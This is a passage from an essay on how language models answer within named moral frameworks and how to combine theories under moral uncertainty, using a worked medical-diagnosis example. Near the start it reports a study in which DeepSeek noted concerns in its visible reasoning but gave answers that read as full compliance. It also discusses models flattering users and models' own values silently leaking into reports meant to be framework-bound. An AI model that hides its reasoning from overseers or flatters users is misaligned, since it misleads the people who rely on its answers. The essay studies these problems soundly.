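| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

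The differences between models are large, and the main resistance result held on the 80 tasks of each kind that Jalal-Kamali hadn't used to develop the categories. The finer labels are less certain. Judges saw a note on what each task was meant to test, and removing it changed many more labels in the second kind of task than in the other two. GPT-5's silence may be specific to requests for its private reasoning, and it might still supply a written Kantian argument if a user asked for one.

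The second kind of task is the closest to a framework request, since a strict Kantian also has to leave out some considerations, such as the good that a lie would do. In 83 of its 100 replies, DeepSeek mentioned the concern it had been told to drop in its visible reasoning, then set it aside without objecting. Jalal-Kamali treats this as a problem for oversight, because the final answers read as full compliance. But when a user has asked for Kant's view, a faithful answer has to leave out outside considerations, even when the model notices them. Training models to object every time would make them worse at this. Developers could instead train them to object when the framework is a pretext for harm.

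### Confirming what the user already believes

A user may request a framework to confirm what he already believes. Suppose a father writes that, as a Catholic, he should cut off his gay son, and asks for the Catholic reasons. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* condemns homosexual acts, but it also calls for respect and compassion towards gay people and rejects unjust discrimination against them. A faithful answer would include both parts rather than flatter him with only the condemnation, and would tell him that the *Catechism* doesn't instruct parents to disown their children.

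Steering and flattery can look alike because both change the answer to suit the user. With steering, the user may choose the framework but not what it implies. Developers could test for flattery by asking the same question within the same framework for two users, one hoping for a yes and the other for a no. If the verdict changes, the model is flattering them. According to Constantin, the new Model Spec tells GPT not to say what it thinks people want to hear, though it may take a side when asked.

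Users can also ask for a Kantian answer, then a utilitarian one, and stop when an answer permits what they want to do. Each answer could be faithful to its framework. The model doesn't need to refuse, but it can mention that it reached the opposite conclusion under the earlier framework.

Some frameworks support the user's prejudice. Suppose a user whose daughter is engaged to a man of another race asks what a segregationist would conclude about mixed marriages. A softened answer would misreport the doctrine. The model can state the conclusion as the segregationist's and decline to advise the user on how to treat the fiancé.

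### Labelling an answer as framework-bound

Anthropic's exemption for answers within a framework applies only when the context is clear, and it covers only whether the model endorses the framework. A detached statement such as "an act utilitarian would hide the diagnosis" is still a sincere claim about what the theory implies, and it can be false. A model that answers as a Shafi'i jurist and invents a hadith has said something untrue about the tradition, regardless of who requested the role.

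The label should be in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that anyone who copies the conclusion also copies the label, and it should be specific enough to check. For the diagnosis, the model could write, "If there is a 10% chance that she finds out, act utilitarianism favours hiding the diagnosis over telling her." This names the version of the theory and the assumption the verdict depends on.

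A label shouldn't become a disclaimer that undercuts the answer, but the model can add facts. If the Jehovah's Witness faces a serious risk of dying without blood, the model should tell her so, in a sentence separate from the one stating her religion's teaching, because she needs to know the risk whichever way she decides. There seems to be no published test of whether labels stop readers from mistaking a framework's verdict for the model's own advice. Researchers could run one by showing people the same answer with and without the label and asking them what the model recommends.

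## Using framework answers to decide under moral uncertainty

A doctor may ask a model what a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist would do when a family wants to hide a patient's terminal diagnosis from her. The answers can disagree even if each is faithful to its framework, and the doctor still has to act. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is about decisions like this, where someone could know every relevant fact and still not know what to do because they don't know which moral theory is correct.

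Most of the rules they discuss use credence, which is the probability the doctor assigns to a theory's being correct, and choiceworthiness, which is how strongly a theory recommends an option. The table gives invented values for both, and a higher choiceworthiness score means a better option. These scores replace the welfare values used earlier.

| Theory | Credence | Hide the diagnosis | Tell her | Ask what she wants to know |
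|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.40 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Kantianism | 0.35 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.25 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Here that is utilitarianism, so the doctor hides the diagnosis.

This rule's verdict depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she learns that utilitarianism comes in two versions, both of which favour hiding the diagnosis, and gives each a credence of 0.20. Kantianism now has the highest credence, at 0.35, so she should tell the patient, although she is no less confident that some utilitarian theory is right. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories count as one if she is certain they will never give different verdicts in a situation she faces. MacAskill and colleagues object that real people's credences would then be spread thinly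 over many theories. Someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different rival theories would have to follow utilitarianism, even when the act it recommended was wrong according to all 98 rivals.

Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, because the credences of theories that agree about a case are added together. Under this rule, the doctor still hides the diagnosis, which has a 0.40 probability of being right. The rule also doesn't account for how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor who must choose between three drugs and is unsure whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. Two of the drugs are each ideal on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though the doctor is certain that it isn't the best one.

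### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Their preferred rule, where the theories' scores are comparable, is to multiply each score by the theory's credence, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total:

- hide: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.75
- tell: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.0
- ask: 0.40 × 7 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 = 7.85

Asking wins easily, although it is the favourite of only the least credible theory.

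The main argument for this rule is that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way. Suppose Sophie is sure she shouldn't eat a chicken if chickens are persons, but doubts whether they are. She can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or what makes something a person, which is a moral one. It would be odd if she had to find out which it was before deciding whether to eat chicken.

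One problem, called fanaticism, is that a theory with very little credence can determine the decision. If the doctor gave 1% credence to a theory under which asking scored −1,000 and the other options scored 0, the total for asking would fall below zero and she would tell the patient instead. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) applies this worry to AI agents and argues that a society is unlikely to accept agents that may ignore moral views in which the society has high credence.

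### Putting theories on a common scale

The calculation also assumes that 10 points for a utilitarian are worth the same as 10 points for a Kantian. Nothing within utilitarianism fixes the size of a point, since multiplying all its scores by four leaves its recommendations unchanged. But multiplying the utilitarian scores in the table by four raises the total for hiding to 16.75 and for asking to only 16.25. The doctor's choice switches to hiding once a utilitarian point is worth more than about 3.6 of the other frameworks' points.

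Even closely related theories are hard to compare. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose they measure a life's value by the square root of its length, and a drug would give a patient nine more years. For a utilitarian who counts years, the drug adds 9 points whatever the patient's age. For the prioritarian, it adds 1 point if the patient would otherwise die at 16 (√25 − √16), but only 0.54 if she would otherwise die at 64. If we treat the drug as equally valuable under both theories, a prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 17 in the second.

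Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons between theories are impossible, and that we should act on the theory we find most credible. MacAskill and colleagues think some theories can be compared, and that the rest can be given "equal say". Ted Lockhart proposed doing this by giving every theory the same best score and the same worst score. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort acts into just two classes. If the best and worst scores are set across all possible decisions, a lie could count as much under an absolutist theory as the worst imaginable catastrophe does under a utilitarian theory with a limited scale. Someone with 1% credence in the absolutist theory would then have to tell the truth to a murderer who asked where her family was.

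Their alternative, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. The virtue ethicist's scores run only from 3 to 9, so the rescaling stretches them the most. The book tentatively recommends rescaling based only on the options in the current decision. If there are only two, every theory ends up with the same gap between its scores, so the result depends only on credences and loses information about the stakes.

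### Theories that yield no numbers

According to MacAskill and colleagues, Kant's theory plausibly ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but doesn't specify how much worse. Islamic law likewise classes acts as obligatory, recommended, neutral, disliked or forbidden, which orders them without measuring the differences between them. A language model asked to score options for a Kantian will probably produce numbers anyway, so the Kantian row in the table may be falsely precise.

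They recommend the Borda rule, which comes from voting theory, for theories that only rank options. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The doctor multiplies each score by her credence in that theory and adds the results. Asking ranks second for the utilitarian and the Kantian, so it scores 0 under each, and first for the virtue ethicist, so it scores 2. Her credence in virtue ethics is 0.25, so asking's total is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The next table compares the rules.

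| Rule | Hide | Tell | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory (its scores) | 10 | 0 | 7 | Hide |
| Option most likely to be best | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Hide |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 4.75 | 5.0 | 7.85 | Ask |
| Variance voting | −0.38 | −0.22 | 0.60 | Ask |
| Borda rule | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | Ask |

When some theories give numerical scores and others only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest rescaling the rankings' Borda scores to have the same variance as the numerical scores. Asking still scores highest overall if the Kantian gives only a ranking.

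The Borda rule ignores the strength of an objection. A Kantian who considers hiding the diagnosis absolutely forbidden can only rank it last, the same as one who mildly dislikes it. The result also depends on how the options are listed. In one of the book's trolley cases, flicking a switch beats doing nothing, but doing nothing wins once flicking the switch left and flicking it right are listed as separate options. The book's remedy is to give each option a size and divide that size between its versions. If a language model writes the list of options, the system would need this correction, because otherwise the model could change the result by describing one act in two ways.

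### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed another approach, which he called "a kind of metaphor". The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to their credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, work out how it might operate. Delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a small party is worth bargaining with. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which prevents an unpopular option from winning by luck.

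In the doctor's case there are 40 utilitarian, 35 Kantian and 25 virtue-ethicist delegates. If everyone votes for their favourite, the utilitarians expect 0.40 × 10 + 0.25 × 7 = 5.75 points on their own scale. The Kantians expect 5.5 and the virtue ethicists 5.55 on theirs. If everyone votes for asking, the utilitarians get 7, the Kantians 8 and the virtue ethicists 9, so all three parties gain from a deal.

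But the deal has to be binding. If the other parties keep to it, the utilitarians can raise their expected score from 7 to 8.2 by voting to hide the diagnosis after all, and the Kantians can raise theirs from 8 to 8.7 by voting to tell her. If both break the deal, their scores return to what they were before it. A working parliament therefore needs rules about promises, which are not part of the metaphor.

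The parliament doesn't need a common scale. Multiplying the utilitarian scores by four changes the choice under expected choiceworthiness, but it doesn't change which deals the utilitarian delegates would accept. The parliament also limits fanaticism, because a theory doesn't get more delegates for assigning extreme stakes to a choice.

The drawback is inconsistency between decisions. With three equally credible theories, two-thirds of delegates might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Taking decisions one at a time can then produce a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Treating all of life's decisions as a single decision would solve this, but Newberry and Ord admit that nobody could work out the answer.

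### When every report leaks in the same direction

These rules take the theories' reports as given. If one language model writes all the reports, its default values may leak into each of them. Suppose every reported score is a mixture, with a share λ coming from the model's default score *d* and the rest from the theory's true score *s*. If *c* stands for the credences, an option's total becomes

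Σ *c*ᵢ[(1 − λ)*s*ᵢ + λ*d*] = (1 − λ) Σ *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + λ*d*

The credences add up to 1, so they don't appear in the last term. The default therefore has a weight of λ whether the doctor is nearly certain of Kantianism or of utilitarianism. Consulting more theories doesn't reduce that weight either.

Suppose the model's default scores are 0 for hiding the diagnosis, 10 for telling the patient and 2 for asking her.

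| Share of default scores (λ) | Hide | Tell | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 5.0 | 7.85 | Ask |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 6.68 | Ask |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 6.5 | 6.10 | Tell |

If all the reports leak, the choice switches when 2.85(1 − λ) = 8λ, at a λ of about 0.26. If only the utilitarian report leaked, the choice would switch at a λ of 0.475. A leak confined to the Kantian or the virtue-ethics report would never change the choice, even if the default replaced that report entirely. Leakage is therefore more dangerous when it shifts all the reports in the same direction.

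Using rankings offers little protection in this case, because under the Borda rule the choice switches at about 0.27, when telling moves above asking in the virtue-ethics report's ranking.

Shared leakage also makes the theories appear to agree more than they do. When λ is 0.3, the gap between the utilitarian and Kantian scores for hiding the diagnosis shrinks from 10 to 7. A doctor might take this as a sign that the theories are converging and trust the answer more, even though leakage has made it less reliable.

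Real leakage is unlikely to be this uniform, but the developer can still use the formula as a check by asking the model for its default scores and comparing them with the combined result. In the last row, telling leads asking by about 0.4 points, while the defaults favour telling by 8, so a leak of about 5% would account for the whole lead. The developer can't use the leakage rate measured on divergent cases directly as λ, because that rate counts changed verdicts and λ is a share of a score. But if that rate is high, the developer shouldn't trust a lead this small.

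### Systems that combine theories

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built an early system of this kind. They trained three copies of a small language model on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics parts of the ETHICS benchmark, then combined the outputs by expected choiceworthiness. On the benchmark's commonsense morality questions, the combination was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% for the separate models.

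The gain from combining theories is weak evidence that doing so leads to better decisions. The test measures agreement with ordinary opinion, and averaging three imperfect predictors often reduces errors whether or not each predictor represents its theory. The utilitarian training data also covered only the wellbeing of the person described, but a utilitarian would count everyone's.

Three doctoral students in philosophy then compared the system with Delphi, the earlier AI system for moral judgments. They approved 14 of the new system's 16 answers and 13 of Delphi's. Each answer was a choice between two options, and Takeshita and colleagues rescaled the scores within each pair, so with equal credences the method was equivalent to a majority vote among the three models. All three students thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. Current language models can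 give reasons, so a user could check each theory's answer before combining it with the others.

More recent work relies more on language models. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) fine-tune an agent using a language model's feedback from several moral theories instead of human feedback. Any shared leakage would then shape the agent's behaviour without a doctor reading the reports first.

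*MET* (2026) has the model choose a rule for handling moral uncertainty, such as committing to one theory, maximising expected value or avoiding the worst outcome. In the diagnosis case, committing to utilitarianism means hiding the diagnosis, while the other two rules favour asking. The model's default values could therefore affect the decision through its choice of rule, even if every report were faithful.

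*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools moral scores from several models, weights each model by its estimated reliability, and then adjusts underperforming models towards the consensus. This method suits cases where disagreement is a mistake, but a Kantian delegate in a moral parliament is supposed to disagree with the others. Also, if the models share a default moral view, the consensus will include it.

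Letting models negotiate has risks. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of two or three models discussed dilemmas over six rounds and worked towards a shared judgment. The groups were more utilitarian than the models on their own. The models had been told to reconsider their positions if warranted, whereas a parliamentary delegate should make concessions without giving up its theory. A developer could check whether delegates keep to their theories by comparing each one's scores before and after the negotiation. It may also be difficult to keep the voting rule secret, as Newberry and Ord's design requires, from delegates trained on their paper.

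Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has an online Moral Parliament Tool for dividing a charitable budget. Users allocate delegates to different worldviews and choose a rule for combining them, so they can see how much the rule affects the division. The tool represents worldviews as numerical profiles, whose assumptions are easier to inspect than a language model's, but users can't use a profile to generate reasoning about a new case. There seems to be no published test of a parliament in which language-model delegates bargain on behalf of named moral theories and the developers also measure leakage.

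### Who sets the credences

MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave open what credences people should have, though they argue for humility. In studies they cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Using a language model to set the credences may not help, because recent studies have found such models overconfident too, as Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note in *Dropouts in Confidence*.

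Surveys are another source of credences. Takeshita and colleagues weighted their three theories equally because about a third of philosophers support each one. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus use a latent class choice model, a statistical method that uses people's choices to infer groups with different priorities and estimate each group's size. That size can then serve as a credence. But the share of people who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct, and a survey of philosophers may give no weight to a patient's religion.

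The best source of credences depends on whose decision it is. A doctor thinking through her own dilemma can reasonably use her own. A hospital that sets a policy for everyone also has to justify it to patients who disagree. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* points out that philosophers have studied one's own uncertainty and other people's disagreement in largely separate research programmes. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) propose systems of agents that represent different social roles. They treat the weighting of perspectives as a policy choice that statistics can't settle, and they want systems to show users whose perspectives contributed to an answer.

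Credences might also need to change with the situation. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that consequentialist theories assume an agent can predict the effects of its actions, which often isn't true. Reducing a theory's weight when its assumptions fail seems sensible, but it can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse according to every theory.

Weighting theories by credence can favor one option even when every theory favors the other on average. In an invented example, two situations are equally likely. In the first, a utilitarian scores option A at 0 and option B at 8, while a Kantian scores them at 10 and 0. In the second, the utilitarian scores them at 10 and 0, and the Kantian at 0 and 8. Both theories give A an average of 5 and B an average of 4. But if utilitarianism has a credence of 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second, and Kantianism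 has the rest, the weighted total in each situation is 1 for A and 7.2 for B. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they attribute it to aggregation methods that ignore context.

Sometimes the exact credences hardly matter. If the doctor keeps her credences in the other two theories in their original proportions, asking the patient remains the best option until her credence in utilitarianism exceeds about 70% or her credence in Kantianism exceeds about 73%. If a system reported these limits, the doctor, the patient's family and the hospital could see that they can disagree widely about moral theory and still agree to ask the patient.
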